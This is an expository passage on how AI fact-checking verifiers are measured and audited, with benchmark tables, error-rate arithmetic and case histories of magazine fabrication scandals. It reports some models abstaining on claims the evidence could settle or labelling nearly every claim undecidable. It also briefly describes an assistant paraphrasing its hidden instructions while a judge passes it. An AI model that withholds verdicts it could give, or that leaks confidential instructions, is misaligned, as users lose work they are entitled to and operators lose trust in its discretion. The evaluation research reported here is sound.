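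All of this depends on the verifier accurately estimating how likely it is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models do this reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also describes other explanations for false answers, including training on ratings from people who prefer to be agreed with, which a change in scoring might not fix. Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives is mathematically convincing, but they didn't train a model under the new scoring to see how much less it would guess.

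A verifier's "not enough information" is a verdict about the evidence, whereas a question-answering model's "I don't know" describes the model's own uncertainty. Benchmarks give full credit for "not enough information" when it is correct, but if few claims in the test call for it, a system that never uses it loses few points.

This may have happened in a 2026 competition for checking claims that combine images and text. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that 78 per cent of the 352 test claims were refuted, 6 per cent lacked enough evidence and 2 per cent had conflicting evidence. The winning system scored 0.57 on refuted claims, 0.29 on conflicting ones and 0.00 on those without enough evidence. The best score on claims without enough evidence was 0.19, from the organisers' baseline, which came last overall.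 But there were only about 21 such claims, and a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found enough of the evidence on the organisers' list.

### How well models recognise undecidable claims

*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more balanced test. Its 53,368 claims concern 80 real databases, with an average of 4.6 million records per claim. A model can't read that much, so it has to write database queries and judge the claim from the results. GPT-5 wrote the claims from known query results, and three models from other companies filtered out about 14 per cent of them as possibly defective.

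A database of Californian schools can illustrate the three kinds of undecidable claims. Some concern facts the database doesn't record, such as whether most families in Hyampom homeschool their children. Some are counterfactual, such as what would have happened to enrolment in Pinecrest if a new school had opened there in 2020. Others are subjective, such as which town has the most nurturing schools. The correct verdict is the same for all three, even though a survey could settle the question about homeschooling and no evidence could settle the one about nurturing.

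Theologitis and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, divided equally among the three verdicts. Seventeen of the models scored below 55 per cent. These are the results for seven of them, in per cent:

| Model | Supported claims recognised | Contradicted claims recognised | Undecidable claims recognised | "Not enough information" verdicts that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
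| GPT-5 mini | 75.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 | 96.3 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 68.2 | 98.3 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9 | 93.4 | 67.3 | 96.2 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.5 | 82.5 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7 | 65.6 | 10.7 | 67.9 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 16.5 | 12.4 | 95.2 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.0 | 4.8 | 98.2 | 35.1 | 36.6 |

Qwen3 1.7B correctly labelled nearly all the undecidable claims, but only because it labelled almost every claim undecidable. Several other open models also overused that label, which the argument about guessing doesn't explain.

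Theologitis and colleagues describe GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as strongly biased against abstaining, partly because they almost never abstained on decidable claims. That seems unfair, since a perfect verifier would never abstain on those claims either. Their real weakness was failing to recognise 22 and 32 per cent of the undecidable claims, respectively. All 30 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the commercial ones were mostly cheap versions, so current leading models may do better. However, missing evidence is easier to recognise in a database than on the web, because a model can list everything a database records but can't list all the pages its search missed.

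Giving a model more text to search can make it worse at recognizing claims that cannot be verified. Pavlíček and colleagues tested their model on 65 undecidable claims about Wikipedia topics, first with a small collection of passages and then with all of Wikipedia to search. With the small collection, which often contained nothing on the subject, the model classified 49 claims correctly. With all of Wikipedia, it classified 14 correctly, and nearly all its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of those verdicts may be defensible, because calling a claim undecidable means only that the annotators found no deciding evidence. But the drop is so large that the model probably often treated a passage on the right subject as proof.

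The way developers train verifiers can cause this error. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained small classifiers on examples in which "not enough information" always came with an empty evidence field. The classifiers recognised every empty field, but none of the cases where the evidence was related to the claim but didn't settle it. Classifiers trained with unrelated passages instead of empty fields did only a little better. On 54 difficult examples that people had confirmed as undecidable, they recognised 22 per cent and labelled 57 per cent as supported. Training on a mixture that included related but indecisive evidence raised recognition to about 92 per cent.

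*When Verification Fails* (2026) finds that models tend to accept a claim when its most noticeable part has support, even if the rest does not. A model might accept that a pool "reopened in 2021 after a full safety inspection" because a newspaper reports the reopening, although no source mentions an inspection. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) address this by splitting a scientific claim into conditions and checking each one before deciding whether to accept, reject or abstain. Accuracy varied only modestly across the six models they tested, while abstaining substantially reduced errors.

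A cautious model may also abstain on claims that the evidence can settle. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for 215 decidable claims, the models left between 8 and 38 per cent of them undecided. Larger models weren't consistently better. Some of these abstentions may have been justified, since nobody checked whether the evidence was complete. Even with complete evidence, abstaining could be reasonable under a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. In the main experiment, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the annotators took this to refute a claim that it was a horror film. The model abstained, arguably correctly, because a film can be both.

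Fixed rules for withholding doubtful verdicts also removed good ones. One rule, meant for claims about what somebody had said, required a second check of who said it and when. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. The program applied the rule to a claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

### Deciding one claim

Suppose a model-written report claims that the swimming pool in Alder reopened in 2021, and that the verifier follows the *LLMpedia* rule. The verifier has found council minutes from November 2020 that record a plan to reopen the pool the next summer, a 2023 visitor guide that lists it as open again, and the local newspaper's 2021 archive, which doesn't mention it.

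The guide supports the first part of the claim, that the pool reopened. For the second part, the year, the minutes record only a plan, which building work could have delayed. The newspaper's omission doesn't contradict the claim, and no source gives a different year. The verdict on the whole claim is therefore "not enough information".

The scoring rule leads to the same decision if the verifier thinks 2021 is 70 per cent likely and a wrong verdict loses 3 points. Accepting the claim has an expected score of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, rejecting it has 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8, and abstaining has 0. At 80 per cent, accepting would score +0.2, but under the *LLMpedia* rule the verifier would still withhold support because no source gives the pool's opening date.

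The verifier should then pass the claim to a person, who can call the town hall. If nobody answers before the deadline, the report can still say that the council planned in November 2020 to reopen the pool the following summer, and that the pool was open by 2023.

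## Measuring how reliable a verifier is

Before relying on a verifier, an editor needs to know how often it makes each kind of mistake. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the verifier either passes a claim or flags it as doubtful. Its *miss rate* is the share of false claims it passes, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of true claims it flags.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

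Suppose a report contains 200 claims, 20 of them false, and a verifier catches 80 per cent of the false claims but also flags 10 per cent of the true ones. It flags 34 claims, of which 16 are false, and passes 166, of which 4 are false. An editor who checks the flagged claims will find that just over half are true.

The verifier judged 178 of the 200 claims correctly, so its accuracy is 89 per cent. A program that passed every claim would score 90 per cent.

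The results also depend on the *base rate*, the share of claims that are false before any check. Here is the same verifier on three texts:

| Text | Flagged claims that are false | Passed claims that are false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 claims, 100 false | 80 of 90 (89%) | 20 of 110 (18%) | 85% |
| 200 claims, 20 false | 16 of 34 (47%) | 4 of 166 (2.4%) | 89% |
| 2,000 claims, 20 false | 16 of 214 (7.5%) | 4 of 1,786 (0.2%) | 89.9% |

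Accuracy is highest for the text where the flags are least useful. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of flagged claims that are false = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

share of passed claims that are false = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

The same verifier can even improve one text and make another worse. Suppose an editor deletes every claim the verifier flags, and we count 9 penalty points for each false claim printed and 1 for each true claim deleted. Without the verifier, each text gets 180 points for its 20 false claims. With it, the penalty falls to 54 points for the 200-claim text but rises to 234 for the 2,000-claim text, because the editor deletes 198 true claims.

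Real base rates vary at least this much. About 0.14 per cent of the references in one set of surveys were invented, while 21 per cent of the decidable claims in JSFactCheckBench were false. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard for document summaries on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent in October 2026.

Researchers often use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims passed. It is 85 per cent for all three texts in the table, while a program that passes everything scores 50 per cent. But it gives the two shares equal weight. On the 200-claim text with 20 false claims, a verifier that catches 14 of them with no false alarms scores 85 per cent, and so does one that catches all 20 but flags 54 true claims.

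### How reliable professionals are

Anecdotes about magazine checkers don't provide miss rates. Helfand's history of The New Yorker's checking department mentions a draft with 79 errors, but calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many errors went undetected. The magazine's published corrections include only the misses that somebody noticed and reported.

Researchers have compared fact-checking organisations with each other. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker. Both had rated only about one in ten of the statements. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated Half True or Mostly False.

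The abstract of an earlier draft, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The result was 0.52. If chance would produce agreement on 30 per cent of statements, for example, a score of 0.52 means the two organisations agreed on about 66 per cent. Lim considered this result much too low for social science. Poynter (2017) called the study's conclusions imperfect and described assigning a rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one.

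A larger comparison was more favourable. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match 749 claims checked by Snopes with similar claims checked by PolitiFact. The ratings were the same for 521 of them (69.6 per cent). The researchers then read the other 228 and explained nearly all the differences:

- In 98 cases, Snopes used a more specific label, such as Miscaptioned or Satire.
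- In 59, the two sites focused on different aspects. Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21 per cent pay rise, but PolitiFact chose Mostly False instead of False because office budgets had gone up.
- In 57, the claims weren't really the same.
- In 13, Snopes had rated a claim Unproven and PolitiFact rated it False.

That left one contradiction, over whether Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. Carson had written "anyone". Snopes took this to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to include any American.

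The figure of one contradiction in 749 probably overstates the agreement. The researchers read only the pairs with different ratings, so some of the 521 matches may also be pairs of different claims that happened to get the same rating. Both sites rate most claims false, which makes agreement by chance likely. Fact-checkers at the two sites also read each other's work, and in one of the 13 cases PolitiFact cited the Snopes article.

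These studies affect how to interpret tests of models. DeVerna and colleagues used PolitiFact's six labels as the correct answers, but if a model's output is Half True where PolitiFact's label is Mostly False, the difference may be no more than would occur between two professional fact-checkers.

Studies of newspapers measure errors in published work, most of which had no separate checker. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes and extends a 2005 study in which Scott Maier sent 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to people named in them as sources. Of the 3,287 who replied, 48 per cent reported at least one factual error. Misquotations were the most common (21 per cent of stories), followed by wrong headlines (15 per cent) and wrong numbers (13 per cent). The total rises to 61 per cent with subjective errors such as overemphasis included,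 according to a table reproduced in Stray's blog post on news accuracy.

The people quoted in a story can be wrong about it too. Slate points out that Maier's follow-up study of corrections assumed that sources were right, but Tillinghast's *Newspaper Errors* found that reporters dispute most of the errors that sources claim. The 48 per cent is also a share of stories, not claims. If each story made 40 checkable claims and errors occurred at random, an error rate of 1.6 per cent per claim would put at least one error in 48 per cent of stories.

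Maier's work also shows why corrections are a poor guide to accuracy. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, he reports that newspapers corrected only 23 of 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors. Most sources never complained, and newspapers corrected only four of the 130 stories where they did.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured reliability more directly for model-written text. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check model-written research reports on questions from the specialists' own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew there were tests and that their full pay depended on passing, but they judged only 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly.

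Four-fifths of those claims were faulty, so even experts working in their own subjects misjudged between 24 per cent of the planted errors (if they got every sound claim wrong) and 49 per cent (if they got every sound claim right). These were dense technical reports, though, in which a single claim can take hours to check.

### What tests of models have found

SAFE, an early model-based verifier that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and compares the claim with short extracts from the results. This method works better for simple facts than for technical ones. On the *DeepFact* benchmark, Huang and colleagues' own verifier, which finds whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them, was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. Their verifier had helped to revise the benchmark's labels, which could have favoured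 it, but the gap is large enough that SAFE is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined how verifiers with similar scores can differ. They tested five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets in which each claim comes with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. GPT-4 Turbo had a balanced accuracy of 76.2 per cent, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller specialised model, had 77.4 per cent.

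The two models often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia split the benchmark into 14 parts and found that in five of them, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one model were flagged by both. On one part, ExpertQA, the models had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo passed 68 per cent of the supported claims and caught 53 per cent of the unsupported ones, while the smaller model did nearly the reverse.

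These differences matter when researchers use a verifier to measure how often a generator makes errors. In the 200-claim example, the verifier flags 17 per cent of the claims although only 10 per cent are false. Someone who knows its error rates can correct for this. If *q* is the share of claims flagged, then

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*),

which gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.10. But the correction works only if the miss and false alarm rates are the same on the new text, and Godbole and Jia found that they varied widely between datasets. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated a generator's error rate by as much as 12.9 percentage points when counting claims, and by 29.8 points when counting whole summaries, where one bad claim makes the summary count as faulty.

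The verifiers also relied too much on similar wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the document. They were also more likely to reject a supported claim if it was heavily paraphrased. Time's checkers, who put a dot over every word, were well placed to catch errors like a copied sentence with one altered detail. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures are weak evidence about current ones, but newer verifiers with equal scores could still make very different errors.

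Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 newer models on a related task. The verifier reads a long piece of model output and decides whether it meets one written requirement. The 2,458 cases come from research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and records of coding work, which average about 49,000. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

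| Verifier | Research reports, overall | Research reports, facts only | Coding records, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 86.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | – | 90.5 |

The best models came close to the human annotators, who had an advantage because their own judgments helped determine the correct answers. The test is easier than checking whether a claim is true, since the verifier doesn't have to search for evidence and the researchers removed ambiguous requirements.

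Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of failure in the models' wrong answers. In *partial satisfaction*, the verifier accepts an output that meets only part of a requirement. In a simplified example, an assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. It refuses to reveal a password-like key but explains that a hidden rule forbids it, which paraphrases the instructions. The verifier passes this response because the assistant kept the key secret. In *requirement expansion*, the verifier adds conditions, such as particular wording, and rejects an output that met the actual requirement.

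In fact-checking, partial satisfaction would produce misses, and requirement expansion would produce false alarms, such as rejecting a correct date because the source doesn't explain why the event happened then. Which failure is more common depends on both the task and the model. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding records but lenient about research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern.

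The newest scores for judging whether a document supports a claim are lower. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson tested their company's system, GauntletScore, which combines the judgments of three models, on the 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact. Its balanced accuracy was 79.51 per cent, compared with 79.45 per cent for the best published rival. The margin of error was about one point either way, so the test doesn't show which is better. GauntletScore's result is an average across datasets, and its scores ranged from 60 per cent on ExpertQA to 91 per cent on REVEAL.

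Two of the three models, used alone, each passed about 89 per cent of supported claims and caught about 67 per cent of unsupported ones. At those rates, a verifier checking the 200-claim report would flag about 33 claims, 13 of them actually false, and miss about 7 other false claims.

The top score has risen only about two points since Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's 77.4, though that result came from a different portion of the benchmark. Models have improved a lot on other tasks in that time, so the benchmark itself may partly explain the small gain.

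### When the correct answers are wrong

If 10 per cent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect verifier will score only about 90 per cent. Errors in the labels also make verifiers look more alike. Suppose that each claim has two possible verdicts, that a verifier's true accuracy is *a*, and that a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

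With *e* = 0.1, verifiers that are really 95 and 98 per cent accurate score 86.0 and 88.4 per cent. The second makes less than half as many errors as the first, but its score is only 2.4 points higher.

The effect is worse when false claims are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are false, and the annotators catch all 20 but also mislabel 2 per cent of the true ones as false. The benchmark then lists about 40 false claims, half of them wrongly. A perfect verifier marks the 20 mislabelled claims as true, and the benchmark counts these as misses, so its measured miss rate is 50 per cent.

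Label errors of this size do occur. *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark of social media claims, takes its labels from notes that users have rated helpful, and an audit found that 90.3 per cent of the labels matched independent verdicts. Two groups who labelled Peng and colleagues' cases agreed on 90.4 per cent of them before the disagreements were reviewed. Seo and colleagues found that correcting bad labels and removing ambiguous examples changed the ranking of verifiers.

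A high score can be misleading too. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that won or tied for first place in every category of a competition on checking scientific claims. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 added, it reached 96.2 per cent on the development data, and its developers attribute most of the remaining errors to the benchmark. But the competition scored claims in pairs, and the system used the pairing as a clue, which it couldn't do with an ordinary report. The developers also found that the order of the released claims revealed the answers, and corrected for it.

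Some benchmarks use models to supply the labels. Leung and colleagues compared how well eight models judged whether sources supported claims, and took the correct answers from a panel of six models. A verifier would therefore lose points for noticing an error the panel had missed and gain points for sharing the panel's mistakes. The eight models' margins of error also all overlapped, so the test couldn't show that any model was better than another.

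*DeepFact* offers a partial remedy. When a verifier's verdict differs from a label, an expert reviews the verifier's evidence and decides whether to change the label before anyone calculates a score. After four rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, the experts' accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8 to 90.9 per cent. But because only disagreement triggers a review, nobody rechecks a claim when the verifier and the label are both wrong in the same way.

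### How to audit a verifier

An organisation can test a verifier on its own texts, rather than depend on other people's benchmarks, by planting errors in them. Somebody takes claims that a person has confirmed, changes a detail in each and sees which changes the verifier catches. The changes should resemble mistakes that generators make. Huang and colleagues based theirs on a pilot study of model failures, and included wrongly attributed citations, reversed causes and missing qualifiers. A verifier that notices a changed year may still miss that "some patients" has become "patients". A person also has to confirm that each change made the claim false, and remove all the planted errors before anyone publishes the text.

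If the verifier catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated miss rate is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 per cent. Because the auditor chose how many errors to plant, the test doesn't measure how many real errors the text contains or what share of the verifier's flags are correct.

To measure how reliable a verifier is, a person has to check real claims, including some that the verifier passed. Checking only the flagged claims reveals false alarms but no misses. Suppose a verifier checks ten reports containing 2,000 claims, flagging 340 and passing 1,660. A person checks all the flagged claims and finds that 160 are false, then checks a random sample of 200 passed claims and finds 5 false. That suggests about 42 misses among all the passed claims, and a miss rate of 42 / (160 + 42), or 21 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is wide, at about 8 to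 37 per cent, because the estimate depends on only five misses. The person should judge the claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts, which might influence their judgement.

Small samples, such as spot checks for invented references, can easily miss rare errors. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* passed claims contains no errors, the true error rate among passed claims could still be as high as 3/*n*. A sample of 100 with no errors is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 3 per cent.

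Newsrooms could use the same method on their published work. Stray suggests checking two random stories a day. He estimates that a newsroom publishing 1,000 stories a month would then know its monthly error rate to within about 10 percentage points. The usual margin-of-error formula gives about 12 points if half the stories contain errors. Combining several months of results would narrow the margin.

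The auditor should report results separately for different types of claim, such as names, figures, quotations and statements about causes. In Peng and colleagues' research reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.2 per cent on format requirements but 85.0 per cent on numerical ones. The auditor should also give a separate figure for the claims that matter most to the reader, since all six verifiers tested on JSFactCheckBench were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones. The test needs enough examples of each type, because five planted quotations, for instance, are too few for a reliable estimate.

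The organisation should repeat the audit whenever the model changes, even if the new model is better overall. In *DeepSciVerify*, GPT-4 correctly recognised 81 per cent of supported claims, 86 per cent of contradicted ones and 74 per cent of those without enough information to judge. GPT-5.4 tended to withhold judgment when the evidence was even slightly incomplete, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to give a definite verdict when it should have withheld judgment. An editor who switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 could therefore see the number of unresolved claims jump even though the writing was no worse.

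A verifier also needs a new audit when its instructions change. On a sample of Peng and colleagues' coding records, telling the verifier to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking about four or five requirements at once lowered every tested model's score on those records, often by more than ten points. Reusing planted errors makes audits comparable, but some errors should be new each time, in case somebody has adjusted the instructions until the verifier catches the old ones.

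## How checking departments have been deceived or overruled

An audit can show how many false claims get past a verifier, but not why. For several well-known magazine failures, courts and inquiries have established what the checkers saw and who made the decisions. Five things went wrong across these cases: the writer supplied the evidence, people took a plausible story for a proven one, nobody contacted the other side, somebody overruled a doubt, and the text never went through checking. Most cases involved more than one of these.

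### Notes as evidence

The New Yorker's checkers collect writers' notes, tapes and transcripts because of Janet Malcolm's 1983 profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, who sued over quotations he denied. When the case reached the Supreme Court, none of the disputed quotations appeared word for word in more than 40 hours of tape, though Malcolm said she hadn't taped every conversation. A jury eventually found in her favour, but Peter Canby explains in Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Yorker's chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017) that the Supreme Court's opinion made magazines responsible for quotations in a way they hadn't been before.

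The notes and tapes also let the checker see how the writer built a scene. In Williams (2020), *How fact-checking and reporting mix*, former checker Jonathan Blitzer recalls being shocked that some of his favourite moments in long articles came from unexpected sources. A writer might reconstruct a drug raid in Mexico from a YouTube clip, part of an interview with an official and a photograph of the street.

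Such a record might have exposed Alastair Reid, who admitted in 1984 that he had used composite scenes in his New Yorker articles about Spain. In one scene, customers in a bar jeer at a television speech by Franco. The bar had closed, and Reid had watched the speech in a private house. The magazine's editor, William Shawn, at first defended Reid but then told the staff that the magazine did not permit composites.

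Checking an article against the writer's notes is a good way to catch honest mistakes. Suppose the notes agree with 95 per cent of the true statements but only 19 per cent of the statements the writer misremembered. Agreement then multiplies the odds that a statement is true by five (95/19). But if the writer invented a statement and wrote notes to match, agreement is no evidence that the statement is true.

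Stephen Glass deceived The New Republic's checkers in the late 1990s by preparing elaborate notes and supporting materials for them, according to *In re Glass* (2014), the Supreme Court of California decision that refused him admission as a lawyer. He testified that "all but a handful" of his 42 articles for the magazine contained fabrications. He knew how checkers worked because he had once headed the magazine's checking department, according to *Who Fact-Checks*, a training guide.

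Joseph Landau, one of the checkers, testified that Glass had a superior reputation for accuracy because his notes were thorough. Glass tended to leave the checking to the last minute, so it was rushed and couldn't happen face to face. When Glass couldn't verify a fact, he promised to phone the source himself. He soon returned with a confirmation and new material, which made Landau more confident in the checking. The checkers were comparing the article with notes and phone calls that all came from Glass.

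In May 1998 a journalist at Forbes Digital Tool warned Charles Lane, the editor of The New Republic, about "Hack Heaven", Stephen Glass's article about a teenager who hacked a software company and extorted money from it. Lane had Glass take him to the building in Maryland where the article said a convention had been held. Someone who worked there told them there had been no such convention. That night Glass made false notes, business cards, a website and a voicemail box, and he got his brother to pose as a source. Lane had made progress by asking someone Glass had not prepared.

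Lane then spent three or four weeks reviewing all 42 articles and concluded that 27 contained fabrications. Years later, Glass admitted to fabrications in four others. Lane had never suspected those four, even though he was looking for inventions by a writer he knew was a fabricator. The magazine promised to strengthen its checking procedures, which Glass had reportedly helped to establish, but Commonweal was not impressed by the editors' explanations.

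### Sixty checkers and one trusted reporter

The German news magazine Der Spiegel had a much larger checking department, with 60 journalists, according to DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star*. The department made 1,153 corrections in a single issue, according to a 2008 University of Hamburg paper cited by Digiday. Yet it failed for years to notice that Claas Relotius, a prize-winning reporter, was inventing people and scenes. He wrote or contributed to about 60 articles for the magazine and its website. When Der Spiegel rechecked them, it found almost all were inaccurate or entirely false, according to *The Relotius Scandal* by Brigitte Fehrle, the outside member of the three-person commission that investigated the case.

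Der Spiegel's commission report, *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), describes how Relotius managed his checkers. He asked them to recheck side issues he claimed to be unsure about, and told them not to bother with other details, saying he had got them from the local police. If they couldn't verify something or sources contradicted it, he often replied that he had seen it himself or read the files on the spot. He was popular and seemed modest, and the checkers accepted these answers too easily.

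Many of his articles were also hard to check from an office in Hamburg. "Löwenjungen" ("Lion Boys"), for example, was about two boys in Iraq whom Islamic State had sent on suicide attacks. A checker can look up the date of an attack, but not what a boy in prison said to the only reporter in the room.

Relotius made his stories more believable by including doubts about them. The editor-in-chief, Klaus Brinkbäumer, was surprised that a woman of almost a hundred who lived in the United States commented on German politics in an interview. But Relotius had mentioned her lapses of memory in the article, which made the interview seem more honest. The opening of "Löwenjungen" struck Brinkbäumer as too perfect, but Relotius had acknowledged that problem in the text too.

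A long run of extraordinary stories should have made people more suspicious. The commission asked experienced reporters whether they had wondered how such a young colleague kept producing them. Most answered that they had thought he was better than they were, or that he always seemed lucky.

The checkers also missed errors they could have found. In 2015 Relotius wrote about an Englishwoman who had used a First World War shell as a vase. The woman and the shell were real, but he wrongly wrote that the shell was still live when she called the police, apparently copying the error from British newspapers. A reader checked the article with simple Google searches and emailed a detailed list of mistakes. The German Times points out that the checkers overlooked a wrong distance in an article about Fergus Falls, Minnesota. The commission's list of causes, quoted in *Fakten versus literarische Qualität*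 (2019), includes the department's failure to find errors that might have exposed him.

The department's reputation even protected Relotius. In 2017 a crew from Der Spiegel's television company tracked down one of the boys from "Löwenjungen". His name and prison were different from those in the article, and the two boys were apparently not brothers. Relotius came to the editing room and explained the differences away. The crew did not investigate further, partly because they assumed that the checkers had verified the article. The juries that gave him prizes also said later that checking the facts was Der Spiegel's job.

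### Talking to one side

Relotius also tried to stop Der Spiegel from publishing some of his articles online or in English, where more of the people he described could have read them. When the Fergus Falls article appeared in 2017, a resident tweeted to Der Spiegel that it was fiction, but nobody at the magazine noticed the tweet.

In November 2014 Rolling Stone published "A Rape on Campus", in which a student called Jackie described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity house two years earlier. The people who could have contradicted the story never heard its details before publication. Within weeks the magazine withdrew the account, asked the Columbia Journalism School to investigate, and gave its investigators the reporter's notes and drafts. The investigators took no payment, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation*.

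*Rolling Stone's investigation*, published by Columbia Journalism Review, concludes that the failure was avoidable and did not come from a lack of resources. The police found no substantive basis for the published account, but neither they nor the investigators could establish what, if anything, happened to Jackie that night.

The checker had spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, going over every detail. Jackie corrected her on some points, which the checker found convincing. The corrections showed that Jackie was paying attention, which is more than the chef Anthony Bourdain's reply to The New Yorker showed. According to Helfand's history, a checker sent him about a hundred facts and he replied, "Looks good." He may have read them all carefully, but he could have given the same answer without reading any. Still, Jackie's corrections couldn't independently confirm her account,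 because they came from her.

Nobody at the magazine spoke to the three friends who, according to Jackie, had met her that night. In her account, one urged her to get help, but the other two worried that reporting the attack would ruin their social lives. The magazine also didn't find the man who had supposedly taken her to the party, a lifeguard at the university pool, and didn't know his full name. For the fraternity's response, the checker relied on its exchanges with the reporter, Sabrina Erdely, who had asked it to comment on allegations of gang rape without giving the date or other details.

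The article probably would not have been published if the missing conversations had taken place. After reading it, the fraternity's officers checked their records and found no party on the night in question and no member who had worked as a lifeguard. The friends later denied saying the words the article quoted.

The subject of an article can help checkers even when it is hostile. To check a long New Yorker article on the Church of Scientology, a checker compiled 938 questions. The church's representatives arrived with 47 binders, four lawyers and two publicists, and answered many of the questions with only "right" or "wrong". Canby did not find those answers useful, but over the day the representatives revealed enough to lead the checkers to new sources.

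### Doubts that changed nothing

Rolling Stone's checker noticed one of the gaps. The article quoted one of the friends refusing to take part in a "shit show", but the quotation had come from Jackie. The checker marked this on a draft, suggested attributing the words to Jackie, and asked whether anyone could confirm them with the friend. She then raised this with Erdely and the story's editor, Sean Woods, who decided they were comfortable with the text as it was. The friend told the investigators the conversation had never happened.

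Woods also cut a passage disclosing that Jackie had refused to give the lifeguard's full name. The article called him "Drew", with no warning that the magazine hadn't confirmed he existed. If the passage had stayed in, readers could at least have judged for themselves how much that mattered.

The checker did not take her concerns to Coco McPherson, the head of her department. McPherson later said that the decision not to contact the friends was made by "editors above my pay grade". Will Dana, the managing editor, had trusted the fact-checking to resolve any problems, even though editors could overrule it. The checker also wrongly thought that the university believed the story.

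Even an editor-in-chief's doubt may not change a text. The New Yorker serialised Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* in 1965. The magazine's editor, William Shawn, asked on a proof how Capote could know what a murder victim had done while alone. Capote had no way to know, but the passage stayed in.

Juan Moreno, a freelancer, raised the doubts that finally exposed Relotius at Der Spiegel. In November 2018 he had to write an article with Relotius about Central American migrants and a group of armed vigilantes at the American border. After seeing the page with its photographs, Moreno searched American media overnight and found that The New York Times had given the main character, "Chris Jaeger", a different surname. He emailed his evidence in confidence to the checker, who replied that he was responsible only for the normal verification of the text and otherwise had to believe the author.

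Moreno then took his evidence to the head of Relotius's department, Matthias Geyer, who warned him that he was ending either a colleague's career or his own. The magazine passed Moreno's email to Relotius and asked for a written response, which gave Relotius time to invent new explanations. Two weeks after the first warning, Der Spiegel published a cover story on climate change with passages by Relotius from the Pacific island of Kiribati, where he had never been.

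Moreno went to Arizona at his own expense and filmed two of the men in the border story, who said they had never met Relotius. Relotius answered with an email that he had doctored to look like proof of a meeting. Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become one of the magazine's chief editors, thought the email was strong enough to cast doubt on the videos, even though it came from Relotius.

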